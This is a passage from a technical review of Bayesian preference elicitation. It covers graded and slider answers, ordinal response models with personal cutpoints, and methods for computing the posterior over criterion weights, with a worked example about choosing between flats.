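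*QUIVER* argues that adjustments have an advantage because they carry the same amount of information whatever the person's preferences are. This is true of the exchange rate the person reports, but not of the weight. If an answer is one point too high, an implied weight of 0.8 becomes 0.83, while one of 0.2 becomes 0.56. The paper also claims that pairwise answers carry almost no information when the person is nearly indifferent, but the opposite holds in the logistic model with weights that sum to 1. For given score differences, a small change in the weights alters the answer probabilities most when the options are nearly tied.

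Adjustments may take little extra effort. *QUIVER* cites an experiment by Haidinger and colleagues in which 83 roofing professionals needed only about 15% more time and cognitive effort for adjustments than for pairwise comparisons. Its own tests, which used simulated decision-makers, do not show that adjustments lead to better recommendations. On both of the harder test problems, the pairwise-only and adjustment-only versions had the same average regret, 2.24 on one and 3.90 on the other. Each version had asked hundreds of preference questions, so the remaining regret may have come from the search for good options rather than uncertainty about the weights.

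Adjusting may also be a different mental task from choosing. Branke, Corrente and colleagues (2015), who let decision-makers propose a new alternative as good as an existing one, note that psychological experiments have found differences between choosing and matching. In Sun and colleagues' apartment study, which used matching questions, the average weight of the middle attribute depended on which attribute served as the yardstick. A normally distributed error centred on the right answer does not describe such a bias, and asking more questions in the same format will not average it out.

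### Experiments with sliders and plain choices

Wilde and colleagues first tested their slider model on simulated drivers whose preferences depended on ten features of a car's path, such as speed and distance from another car. They drew 71 sets of weights and tested each at four saturation levels, for 284 runs per method. As the baseline, they used a choice between A, B and "about equal", because choices without the third answer did slightly worse. They measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights, which is 1 when the proportions are right.

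After 20 questions, alignment was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with choices when queries were picked for the largest expected reduction in uncertainty (information-gain queries). With random queries, it was 0.75 and 0.64. The appendix gives slightly different figures for information-gain queries, 0.90 with the slider and 0.79 with choices. It also reports an alignment of 0.81 after ten slider answers, slightly better than after 20 choices. However, the simulated drivers' answers followed the program's response model exactly, so the gain shows what a slider can add when that model is right.

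The effect on the chosen path was much smaller. With information-gain queries, the best path under the estimated weights already achieved 97% of the maximum reward after 20 choices, and the slider raised this to 100%. As with the three flats, a fairly rough estimate of the weights was often enough to find the best option.

The team then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 participants respectively, in which people taught a robot arm how to serve a drink. The paths differed in drink, speed, height and how the arm moved around a pan. Each person answered ten questions per method, then rated the path that the program estimated to be best for them. They also answered ten further slider questions, which the team used to test how well each posterior predicted new answers.

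| Measure | Queries | Choice with "about equal" | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of ten new answers | random | −51.2 | −36.2 |
| Log-likelihood of ten new answers | information gain | −46.0 | −28.8 |
| Rating of the resulting path, 1 to 5 | random | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Rating of the resulting path, 1 to 5 | information gain | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Ease of answering, first study | both kinds | 4.5 | 3.8 |
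| Ease of answering, second study | information gain | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The slider predicted new answers significantly better than plain choices did in both studies. The new answers were slider positions, which might have favoured the slider, but it also predicted better when Wilde and colleagues tested the first study's data on a mixture of slider answers and choices. People found plain choices easier and did not rate the slider as more expressive. Their ratings of the resulting path did not differ significantly between the formats. Most of these ratings were around 4 or higher, which left little room for improvement, and the studies could have missed a moderate difference because they had so few participants.

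Even the slider's predictions were not very good. If the scores are natural logarithms of the answers' probabilities, a program that assigned equal probability to all 21 positions would have scored −30.4. Only the slider with information-gain queries scored higher, and only slightly. In an earlier pilot with three people, the noise level that best predicted their answers was 0.35, well above the 0.1 used in the main simulations. Wilde and colleagues suspect that their response model may be inaccurate.

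### When the grade carries no information

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that a ranking can become more accurate when the analyst keeps only the direction of each graded answer. In their model, an answer $k$ is a whole number from $-K$ to $K$, excluding zero, and positive numbers favour A. Its probability is proportional to $\exp(\phi(\text{sign}(k)\Delta) + \psi(k))$, where $\Delta$ is A's utility minus B's. The function $\phi$ is increasing and satisfies $\phi(-\Delta) = -\phi(\Delta)$, while $\psi$ determines how often people use each grade and is the same for $k$ and $-k$.

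Summing over all answers to get the normalising constant shows that the likelihood has two separate factors:

$$P(k \mid w) = \frac{e^{\phi(\text{sign}(k)\Delta)}}{e^{\phi(\Delta)} + e^{-\phi(\Delta)}} \times \frac{e^{\psi(|k|)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\psi(j)}}$$

The first factor is the probability of the direction, and the second is that of the grade given the direction. The weights affect the answer only through $\Delta$, which does not appear in the second factor, so that factor is the same for every candidate weight and cancels in Bayes' rule. A program with this response model would reach the same posterior after "A much better", "A slightly better" and plain "A over B".

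Xu and colleagues analyze a counting algorithm that adds up the grades and ranks the options by their totals. Suppose A receives two grades of +1 (slightly better than B) and one of −2 (much worse than B). The total is zero, although A won two of the three comparisons. In this model the size of a grade is pure chance, so including it only adds noise to the total. Xu and colleagues prove that, as comparisons accumulate, the risk of misranking two options when the algorithm counts only which option won each comparison becomes negligible compared with the risk when it adds up grades.

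The counting algorithm needs more comparisons with grades than without, and how many more depends on how widely the grades vary. For two nearly equal options, the limiting formulas in the paper imply that the number of comparisons rises by a fraction $1/\text{SNR}$, where SNR is the square of the average grade size divided by the variance of grade size. In two of the simulated settings, each with four grades, this fraction is 22% and 28%.

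The key assumption is that the grade is independent of the utility difference, and it fails in the flats example with ordered logit. There, a person who has answered in favour of A says "much better" with probability 0.14, 0.24 or 0.91, depending on whether their weight on quiet is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Under independence, these probabilities would be equal. In sport, independence would mean that a dominant team, when it wins, wins by no more than a team that is barely better than its opponent.

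Xu and colleagues motivate their model with basketball scores, film ratings and ratings of language model answers, where large differences are rarer than small ones. Their model is compatible with that pattern, but ordered logit also predicts it when most pairs are close in utility.

They also tested the algorithm on film ratings. For each pair of popular films, they used 70% of the users' comparisons to predict which film the remaining comparisons would favour. Counting how many users preferred each film gave significantly better predictions than adding up the rating differences. However, they scored the predictions by the direction of each held-out comparison, ignoring its size. If most viewers slightly prefer one film and a minority strongly prefer the other, the sum of differences can point to the minority's favourite, which the test counts as a mistake. The test also pooled different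 people's tastes, so it provides little evidence about learning one person's weights.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion because it treats the binary label as a noisier copy of the graded one, the reverse of Xu and colleagues' model. It gives each grade a number between 0 and 1 and requires the average to equal the probability that a random member of the population prefers A. Suppose that probability is 0.8. Binary labels are then 1 for 80% of raters and 0 for the rest, with a variance of 0.16. If "same" counts as 0.5, the labels could instead be 1 for 60% of raters and 0.5 for 40%, which keeps the average at 0.8 but reduces the variance to 0.06.

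Liu and colleagues' condition can fail if raters do not know what the grades mean, so the researchers suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that option. For a single decision-maker with logistic answers and $\gamma = 1$, a 75% chance of choosing A corresponds to a utility difference of 1.1 points.

Grades therefore help to the extent that people use the stronger ones more often when the utility difference is larger, and this effect weakens as answers get noisier. If $\gamma$ were 0.1 in the flats example, the probability of "much better", given an answer in favour of A, would be 0.88, 0.90 or 0.92 under the three weights, so the grade would hardly distinguish between the weights.

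### Whether asking for more makes people less accurate

If a program uses the right response model, taking the grade into account cannot make its decisions worse on average. This assumes that people would choose the same item whether or not they were also asked for a grade, but asking for one may change how they judge. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested a related concern in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven online experiments with 100 people each. One version of the questions asked for a number for each item, such as a person's age or the relevance of an image to a search. The other showed the items in pairs and asked which had the higher number. The researchers then converted the numbers from the first version into comparisons.

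Direct comparisons had a lower error rate in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% with comparisons and 46% with converted numbers, and for the areas of circles it was 6% and 18%. Two tasks had no correct answer, so the measure was disagreement between people. The differences there were smaller, with 29% and 31% for advertising taglines, and 22% and 27% for the relevance of images. People apparently do not compare two items by first putting a number on each.

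People also took longer to give numbers, with a median of 181 seconds against 98 for the circles. Part of that difference is probably because one comparison covers two items, so the people who compared gave fewer answers.

These experiments give reason for caution about asking for scores in isolation, but they give less reason for caution about graded comparisons, in which the person still sees both options. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise of each format on a few questions with known answers before choosing between them. Preferences have no known correct answers, so a designer has to estimate the noise from repeated questions or held-out choices.

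### People who use the scale differently

People mean different things by "slightly". In the flats example, the recommendation of C after "A slightly better" depended on a cutpoint of 2 points. If the person says "much better" only for differences above 3 points, the correct posterior after that answer is 0.021, 0.662 and 0.317, and flat A is better than C by 6.12 to 6. A program that assumed a cutpoint of 2 would wrongly recommend C, even though it had correctly interpreted which flat the answer favoured.

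Such differences are common in surveys. *Modelling Ordinal Responses with Uncertainty* (2016) describes respondents who, when unsure, tend to pick the end points of a scale, the middle categories or only one side of it. A program also can't easily predict how someone will use a scale based on characteristics such as age and education. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), people used interactive sliders to show how far apart they considered neighbouring points of a survey scale. Such characteristics mostly did not explain the differences between their answers, although the study may have missed small effects. The program therefore has to learn each person's cutpoints from that person's answers.

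Several models let people differ in how they use the answer scale. *Efficient pairwise preference elicitation allowing for indifference* (2017) gives each decision-maker a personal threshold below which they call two options equal. *Modeling Human Responses by Ordinal Archetypal Analysis* (2024) gives each person their own noise level and their own cutpoints between answer categories, but a few answers are not enough to estimate so many parameters. A solution with fewer parameters, which *Modelling Ordinal Responses with Uncertainty* attributes to earlier work on questionnaires, is a random effect that widens or narrows the distances between a person's cutpoints. It uses one number per person to represent how readily they say "much better".

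When many comparisons are available, a program can fit the cutpoints together with the utilities. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for graded comparisons of language model answers. It proves that if some setting of the model places every training comparison in the correct interval, multiplying all utilities and cutpoints by the same number above 1 always improves the fit. The estimates would then grow without limit, so the paper adds a penalty on large cutpoints. In a Bayesian program, a prior on the cutpoints prevents this growth, and requiring the weights to add up to 1 also fixes the scale of the utilities.

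Afsharrad and colleagues also found that fitting the cutpoints together with the reward model worked better than fitting them afterwards. On 448 new comparisons with a seven-level scale, their model predicted the grade to within one level 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best ordinary reward model with cutpoints fitted afterwards. Making the cutpoints symmetric, so that "A much better" and "B much better" require equally large differences, usually worked better than fitting each side separately.

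Fitted cutpoints can also correct for mistakes that all raters share. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one level to imitate poor calibration, the accuracy of the reward models hardly changed, even when every label was shifted. Differences between raters are still a problem if everyone shares one set of cutpoints. If half the raters are strict and half are lenient, a single fitted boundary between "slightly" and "much" will be wrong for both groups.

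With only one person and a few answers, the program can average over the possible cutpoints. Suppose 2 and 3 points are equally likely before the person says "A slightly better". The answer raises the probability of 3 points to 59%, because a wider "slightly" category makes that answer more likely. The posterior for the weights becomes 0.023, 0.717 and 0.260, and flats A and C are nearly tied in expected utility, at 5.997 and 6. The answer shows which flat in the pair the person prefers, but not whether the preference is weak enough to make the compromise flat the better choice.

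A comparison that gives no information about the weights can settle this. Since the weights add up to 1, a flat that scores (6, 6) is 2.5 points better than one that scores (3.5, 3.5), whatever the weights are. Someone who calls this difference "slight" probably has a cutpoint above 2.5 points, and someone who calls it "much better" probably has one below 2.5. An ungraded query about the same pair would provide no useful information.

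## Computing the posterior over weights

With three candidate weights, Bayes' rule takes three multiplications and a division. Real weights can take any value, and a grid of candidates soon becomes too large as criteria are added. In steps of 0.01, there are 101 ways to divide a total weight of 1 between two criteria, 176,851 ways for four criteria and about 4 trillion for ten. Beyond a few criteria, a program needs a formula for the posterior or a good approximation to it.

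### Why a Gaussian prior does not stay Gaussian

Many programs start from a Gaussian prior over the weights with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $V$. The diagonal of $V$ holds the variance of each weight. Each off-diagonal entry is the covariance of two weights, which is positive if they tend to be above or below their means together.

If the person could report the utility difference between two flats as a number, with a normally distributed error, the posterior would be Gaussian too. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function of the weights, the log-likelihood of such a report is also quadratic, and adding them gives another quadratic. A choice between the flats is different. Let $d$ be the vector of A's scores minus B's, so that $d^\top w$ is the utility difference. After the answer "A over B", the probit model gives

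$$\log p(w \mid A \text{ over } B) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(w-m)^\top V^{-1}(w-m) + \log \Phi\!\left(\frac{d^\top w}{\sigma}\right) + \text{constant}$$

The second term is almost flat where A is much better and falls steeply where B is much better. The answer therefore lowers one side of the bell curve and barely changes the other, so the posterior is skewed. The logistic model has the same effect.

Each further answer adds another such term, usually in a new direction. Once the answers are known, the posterior is a single Gaussian that each answer has cut off or gradually reduced on one side. The hard part is computing averages over this distribution. Guo and Sanner overstate the difficulty when they describe the exact posterior as a mixture of truncated Gaussians whose number grows exponentially with the number of queries.

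For probit answers, Durante (2018), in *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normals*, proved that the posterior is a unified skew-normal distribution, which is the Gaussian prior multiplied by one factor $\Phi$ per answer and then normalised. With $n$ answers, the normalising constant is the probability that $n$ correlated normal variables all fall on the observed side, which computers can evaluate accurately for up to a few hundred answers. This result supplied a conjugate prior for the probit model, meaning a prior that keeps the posterior in the same family, although the description of the posterior still gets longer with each answer. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, nevertheless wrote that no conjugate prior was known for this problem.

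### Weighted samples

The simplest remedy is to replace the grid with a random sample. The program draws perhaps 10,000 candidate sets of weights from the prior, gives them equal importance, and updates each set's importance by Bayes' rule, as with the three weights in the flats example. This method works with any prior and any response model, including models with sliders and unknown cutpoints.

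However, fewer candidates in the sample remain plausible as answers accumulate. If each answer makes half of the remaining candidates implausible, ten answers leave about one in a thousand. A standard warning sign is a low effective sample size, defined as $1/\sum_i \omega_i^2$, where the importances $\omega_i$ add up to 1. For the three weights on quiet, it starts at 3 and falls to 1.8 after the answer "A over B".

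Importance sampling works better when the candidates come from a distribution close to the posterior. In *Leave Pima Indians alone*, Chopin and Ridgway (2015) draw candidates from a quick Gaussian approximation to the posterior, then weight each by its prior density times its likelihood, divided by its density under the approximation. They call this method their "gold standard" because the code is simple, the calculation is easy to run in parallel, and the error is easy to estimate. However, the variance of the importance weights can grow exponentially with the number of coefficients.

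### Markov chains and latent utility differences

Markov chain Monte Carlo samples from the posterior by repeatedly moving a single candidate set of weights. In the Metropolis version, the program proposes a small random change to the weights. It accepts the change if the posterior density rises, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. After "A over B", the program always accepts a proposed move from a weight of 0.5 to 0.8, and accepts the reverse move 51% of the time (0.5/0.985). The program doesn't need to compute the normalising constant, because it cancels in the ratio. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

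Successive positions in a random walk resemble each other, so 10,000 steps carry less information than 10,000 independent draws. The problem grows with the number of criteria, because the walk needs more steps to cross the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope of the log density to make longer moves, but it needs careful tuning.

Data augmentation is a Markov chain method that exploits the structure of the probit model. The program pretends that the person first perceived a numerical utility difference $z = d^\top w + \varepsilon$, with normal noise $\varepsilon$, and then reported only its sign. The program alternates between two steps:

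1. Given the current weights, draw a $z$ that agrees with the answer.
2. Given $z$, draw new weights as in a linear regression, where the posterior is Gaussian.

Suppose the two weights in the flats example have independent priors, each with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, and do not have to add up to 1. The difference vector for A and B is (7, −7), and the noise has $\sigma = 1.81$, which roughly matches a logistic answer precision of 1. If the current weights are (0.5, 0.5), the program draws $z$ from a normal distribution with mean 0, keeping only positive values. With $z = 1.4$, the regression step gives a Gaussian with mean (0.554, 0.446), from which the program draws the next weights. If these are (0.70, 0.35), the next $z$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 2.45, again restricted to positive values. Over many rounds, $z$ averages 2.14 and the weight on quiet averages 0.583.

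With several answers, the program draws one $z$ for each answer and uses them all in the regression. Bourdache and colleagues use a variant in which the posterior is the average of the Gaussians obtained from many draws of $z$. Such an average is generally not Gaussian when the means differ, although they state that it is Gaussian because each component is. Carrying a single Gaussian forward to the next question is therefore a further approximation.

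Durante avoids running a Markov chain by drawing all the latent differences jointly, then drawing the weights given those differences. The draws are exact and independent. On a gene expression problem with 517 coefficients and far fewer observations, the method produced 887 draws per second, compared with 13 to 19 for three Markov chain methods. Preference elicitation usually involves fewer coefficients, so the gap would be smaller. But it also involves few answers, and the method works best when there are few.

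### Replacing the posterior with a Gaussian

A program can also approximate the posterior with a new Gaussian after each answer. Sauré and Vielma's 2019 method does this, and *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* describes it as allowing for response errors while being as intuitive as the set-based approach.

The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the peak of the posterior and takes its covariance from the curvature there. With a Gaussian prior and probit or logistic answers, the posterior has a single peak, which Newton's method usually finds in a few steps. But if the posterior is skewed, its peak differs from its mean, and the curvature at the peak gives little information about the tails.

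Moment matching instead computes the mean and covariance of the skewed posterior and uses the Gaussian that has the same ones. For a probit answer in favour of A, let

$$s^2 = d^\top V d + \sigma^2, \qquad z = \frac{d^\top m}{s}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $z$ now stands for a standardised expected difference. The new mean and covariance are

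$$m' = m + \lambda\,\frac{V d}{s}, \qquad V' = V - \lambda(\lambda + z)\,\frac{V d\, d^\top V}{s^2}$$

$\Phi(z)$ is also the predicted probability that the person will choose A. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses a similar formula to estimate the value of a comparison before asking for it.

For the flats, the update runs as follows:

- The prior has mean (0.5, 0.5) and covariance $\begin{pmatrix} 0.04 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}$.
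- The difference vector is (7, −7), so $d^\top V d = 0.04 \times 98 = 3.92$. Adding $\sigma^2 = 3.28$ gives $s^2 = 7.20$ and $s = 2.68$.
- The expected utility difference is 0, so $z = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.798$.
- $Vd$ is (0.28, −0.28), so the mean moves by $0.798 \times 0.28/2.68 = 0.083$ in each direction, to (0.583, 0.417).
- The variances fall by $0.637 \times 0.0784/7.20 = 0.0069$ and the covariance rises by the same amount, giving $\begin{pmatrix} 0.0331 & 0.0069 \\ 0.0069 & 0.0331 \end{pmatrix}$.

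The expected utilities of A, B and C are now 6.08, 4.92 and 6, so the program recommends A, which leads C by only 0.08. A's lead was larger in the earlier example with three candidate weights because the prior in that example was more spread out.

For one probit answer, this mean and covariance are exact, and only the skew is missing. Errors accumulate over further answers because each update starts from an approximation, and the result depends on the order of the answers. Expectation propagation reduces both problems by returning to earlier answers, removing each one's contribution and recalculating it given the others, until the results stabilize. Chopin and Ridgway report that it is often more accurate than Laplace, although in 2015 there was little theory to guarantee that it converges. Laplace is easier to adapt to a new prior or response model.

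### What a diagonal covariance loses

Guo and Sanner adapt TrueSkill, a system for rating players from the results of their games. They treat each option as a team and the weights that contribute to its utility as the players. Their method matches moments after each answer but keeps only the means and variances, so the covariance matrix is always diagonal. With 100 weights, it stores 200 numbers instead of the 5,150 needed with a full covariance matrix.

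In the flats example, that means throwing away the new covariance of 0.0069. The answer "A over B" lowered the variance of the difference between the two weights from 0.080 to 0.052 and left the variance of their sum at 0.080. Setting the covariance to zero makes both variances 0.066. This undoes half of the reduction in the variance of the difference, and it lowers the variance of the sum even though the person's answer gave no information about the sum.

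| Method | Mean weight on quiet | Probability that A really is better than B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.583 | 76.4% |
| Moment matching | 0.583 | 76.7% |
| Moment matching, diagonal covariance | 0.583 | 74.1% |
| Laplace | 0.573 | 74.4% |

These differences are small after one answer, but the diagonal method discards the covariance between the weights after every question. It also cannot represent the constraint that the weights add up to 1, under which a higher weight on quiet requires a lower weight on the commute. With the same variances and a covariance of −0.04, which enforces this constraint, the same answer would move the mean weight on quiet to 0.634 instead of 0.583.

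### Variational inference

Variational inference chooses a convenient family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, use Dirichlet distributions, which produce only nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If $q(w \mid \theta)$ is the Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\theta$, the program maximises

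$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\text{answers}, w) - \log q(w \mid \theta)\big]$$

This quantity, the evidence lower bound, equals the log probability of the answers minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The log probability of the answers does not depend on $\theta$, so maximising $L$ minimises the divergence.

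The program estimates the slope of $L$ from random draws of $w$ and adjusts $\theta$ in small steps. Because a naive estimate is very noisy, Wang and colleagues draw standard normal noise and turn it into weights with a smooth function of $\theta$, which lets the program calculate how each draw would change if $\theta$ changed. This "reparameterization trick" cut the median variance of the estimated slope from 7.35 to 0.02 on one dataset. An inference takes less than a second.

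Weights produced in this way only approximately follow a Dirichlet distribution, contrary to what the paper states. For two weights and a flat Dirichlet, the transformation gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.21 instead of the correct 0.29, so the draws are too concentrated. The approximation improves as $\theta$ grows, so it is worst at the start, when the program has few answers. A Dirichlet distribution also makes any two weights negatively correlated, so the program cannot represent evidence that two criteria are either both important or both unimportant.

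Wang and colleagues compared their variational Bayesian method with a set-based one, using simulated decision-makers on eight real datasets. They scored how strongly each result supported the true preference between every pair of options (higher is better). When all the answers were right, the set-based method scored slightly higher on seven of the eight datasets. When 30% of the answers were biased, the variational method scored higher on all eight, with 0.856 against 0.799 on the first. Its advantage thus came from tolerating mistakes. The reparameterization trick raised the average scores by less than 0.01.

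### Which method to use

Speed matters most when a program is choosing its next question, because it may need a posterior for every possible answer to every candidate query. With 20 options and three possible answers per pair, that is 570 updates. The full search took Guo and Sanner's program about 10 seconds in 2010. A program can use a slower, more accurate calculation for the final recommendation.

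The table gives rough guidance for a session with tens of answers.

| Method | Accuracy | Speed | Number of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sample from the prior | Good until few candidates remain plausible | Very fast | A few |
| Importance sampling from a Gaussian approximation | As good as desired with enough draws; error easy to estimate | Fast | Small to moderate |
| Metropolis | As good as desired with enough steps | Slow | Small to moderate |
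| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | As good as desired with enough steps | Slow, but needs fewer steps | Up to hundreds |
| Data augmentation | As good as desired with enough steps | Cheap steps, similar successive draws | Moderate to large |
| Skew-normal sampler | Exact for probit answers and a Gaussian prior | Fast up to a few hundred answers | Up to hundreds or more |
| Laplace | Misses skew; unreliable near the limits of the weights | Very fast | Up to hundreds |
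| Moment matching | Misses skew; errors build up in a single pass | Very fast | Up to hundreds, more if diagonal |
| Variational inference | Limited by the chosen family | Under a second in Wang and colleagues' tests | Moderate to large |

For a choice with five or six criteria, it is hard to do better than importance sampling. Chopin and Ridgway make a similar point about statistics papers that showcase elaborate algorithms on a diabetes dataset with eight variables, where methods even simpler than Gibbs sampling (the general technique behind data augmentation) do very well. When there are about 100 variables, few methods remain competitive.

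### Where the prior comes from

After a few answers, the prior can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Suppose the weights add up to 1. With a Gaussian prior that has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, the answer "A over B" moves the mean weight on quiet to 0.634. With a flat prior between 0 and 1 and a logistic model of the answers, it moves to 0.733.

A Gaussian prior also allows impossible values, here giving a 0.6% probability to a negative weight on quiet and the same to a weight above 1. A program can rule these out by discarding such draws or by using a Dirichlet prior, but the Laplace approximation can fail under this constraint. With the flat prior, the density after "A over B" rises up to a weight of 1, so the peak is at the limit, far from the mean of 0.733, and the curvature there does not describe the distribution.

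Wang and colleagues use the flat Dirichlet because it favours no set of weights over another. But when there are many criteria, a flat prior gives little probability to weights dominated by one criterion. With ten criteria, the probability that one of them has more than half of the total weight is only 2%. Yet in the rental and film experiments by Morris, Carlson and colleagues, basing a decision on a single attribute was a common shortcut. A Dirichlet prior with parameters below 1 gives more probability to such lopsided weights.

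The effect of a flat prior also depends on how the program represents utility. Wang and colleagues let the value of a score rise along several straight segments and put the flat prior on the gains from all the segments. With two criteria of four segments each, the total weight of a criterion has a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with 0.29 when each has one segment. Using more segments therefore concentrates the prior around equal weights for the two criteria.

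A program can learn a prior from people assessed earlier instead of choosing one by convention. Chajewska and Koller used interviews with 51 women at a prenatal diagnosis centre, each of whom had assessed 22 outcomes by two methods. Their model assumes the population contains several groups, with utility parameters that follow a Gaussian distribution within each group. Without group labels, the learning algorithm estimates how likely each woman is to belong to each group, recalculates the groups' means and covariances, and repeats until the estimates settle.

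The best model had three groups for both interview methods, and models scored higher when the groups differed in how they combined the criteria. The researchers caution that 51 women are too few to reveal the true structure. In tests on artificial data, the learned prior gave more accurate estimates of people's utility parameters than fitting each person's answers alone.

A learned prior pulls each person's estimated utility function towards those of the people already in the database. This improves the estimate when an unusual answer is a mistake, but makes it worse when the person really is unusual. Chajewska and Koller suggest using the model to spot such people and asking them more questions, which is better than silently correcting their answers.

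### When there are no known criteria

A Gaussian process can model utility when nobody can list the criteria, as when people compare photographs, or when the criteria are known but utility is not a weighted sum of them. It puts the prior directly on the utilities of the options. For any finite set of options, these utilities have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a function called the kernel gives the covariance between each pair.

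A weighted sum with a Gaussian prior on the weights is a special case, in which the covariance between the utilities of $x$ and $x'$ is $x^\top V x'$. With the prior from the worked update, the correlation is 0.84 between the utilities of flats A and C, and 0.42 between those of A and B. Learning that A is good therefore raises the estimate for C more than the one for B. Other kernels depend only on how similar two options are, so the program can learn almost any smooth utility function. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that kernels also exist for images and graphs.

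The posterior is non-Gaussian for the same reason as before, and similar methods apply. Chu and Ghahramani used the Laplace approximation in 2005, and Benavoli and colleagues later showed how to sample from the exact skewed posterior when answers follow a probit model. Pairwise Gaussian processes are still in use, for example in *LILO* (2025), where a language model turns a person's written feedback into pairwise preferences and a Gaussian process learns utilities from them.

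However, a program that uses a general kernel has to learn from the answers that more quiet is better. For an option unlike any in the comparisons, the estimate stays close to the prior. The amount of computation also grows with the number of options compared instead of the number of criteria.

Answers from earlier users can make up for some of this. In *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, Bonilla, Guo and Sanner multiply a kernel for items by a kernel for people, so that similar people are expected to like similar items. They tested this on rankings of ten types of sushi by 5,000 people in Japan, training on only 50 people at a time. For the same number of questions, their program recommended better sushi than Guo and Sanner's diagonal method. That comparison does not separate the benefit of the Gaussian process from that of using other people's answers. In a second test, learning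 from earlier users which features make people and items similar gave significantly better recommendations than the same model with default settings.

### Checking the computed posterior

A posterior is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. An analyst can test this on simulated decision-makers, whose true weights are known:

1. Draw true weights from the prior.
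2. Simulate answers with the response model, choosing the questions as the real program would.
3. Compute the posterior from these answers alone.
4. Record whether the true weight lies in, say, the 90% interval, and repeat many times.

About 90% of the intervals should contain the true weight. If far fewer do, the computed posterior is too narrow. A more thorough check records the true weight's rank among draws from the posterior. Every rank should be equally common.

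The flats example shows why this works. If we simulate 3,000 people, with 1,000 at each of the three weights, and ask each to compare A with B, the logistic model with $\gamma = 1$ predicts that about 15, 500 and 985 people in the three groups choose A. Of the 1,500 who choose A, 65.7% have a weight of 0.8, which is the posterior probability of that weight after "A over B".

This test can find errors in the algorithm or the code, but it assumes that the response model is correct. The analyst should therefore repeat it with people who answer differently from what the program assumes. If their real precision is 0.25, about 259, 500 and 741 choose A. Of those who choose A, 49% have a weight of 0.8 and 17% have a weight of 0.2, but the program still reports 66% and 1%.

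*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* reports both kinds of test for people who state how many times better one option is than another. In the main test, the program stopped once an upper bound on the posterior probability of losing more than 5% of the best option's value fell to 10%. With the recommended prior on the size of the errors, such losses occurred in 0.1% to 9.5% of the runs stopped by this rule, depending on the true noise and the number of options. With a prior that put more weight on smaller errors, the rate rose to 17.1–17.7% in the noisiest settings. Because the bound adds up the risks from all rival options, it tends to exceed the real probability, so the low rates do not by themselves show poor calibration.

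The paper also explains why a program can choose each question based on earlier answers without correcting the posterior. The likelihood is the same as for a fixed list of questions, as long as the choice depends on the true weights only through those answers.

Calibration measured on simulated people is averaged over the prior. A program with a learned prior can be well calibrated for the population as a whole but overconfident about everyone in a small minority, so the analyst should also check calibration separately for people with unusual weights. The true weights of real people are unknown, but the program can predict each answer before asking the question. If it gives a probability of 80% to each of 100 answers and only 60 predictions are correct, something in the prior, the response model or the computation is wrong.

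## Choosing a recommendation by posterior expected utility

Once a program has a posterior over the weights, it needs a rule for turning that posterior into a recommendation. The usual Bayesian rule averages each option's utility over the posterior,

$$\mathrm{EU}(x) = \int u(x; w)\, p(w \mid \text{answers})\, dw$$

and recommends the option with the highest average. Recommending a set of options for the person to pick from needs a different formula, which is closely tied to the choice of questions.

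Before the program asks any questions, flats A and B each have an expected utility of 5.5 and flat C has 6, so the program recommends C. C is the best flat under only one of the three weights, but it is never a bad one. After the answer "A over B", A's expected utility rises to 6.86 while C's stays at 6, so the program recommends A.

Minimising expected regret leads to the same choice as maximising expected utility, as Viappiani and Boutilier point out. An option's regret under a given weight is the best option's utility minus its own. The best option's utility does not depend on the recommendation, so each option's expected regret is the same number minus its expected utility. After "A over B", the expected regret is 0.21 for A and 1.07 for C. Their expected utilities also differ by 0.86.

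### The argument for averaging

The case for the rule rests on four premises:

1. The person has one utility function, and the program knows its form, so only the weights are unknown.
2. The posterior gives the right probabilities for those weights.
3. Utilities under different weights share a common scale. A point gained if the weight on quiet is 0.2 counts as much as a point gained if it is 0.8.
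4. When the result of a choice is uncertain, the best choice is the one with the highest expected utility.

Given these premises, recommending flat A is a gamble that yields 3.4, 5.5 or 7.6 points depending on an unknown weight, and the program should compare such gambles by their averages.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a simple argument for the last premise. A good decision rule should depend on every possible outcome of an act, not just the best, worst or most likely one, and it should give more weight to more probable outcomes. This makes averaging attractive, but other rules also meet these requirements.

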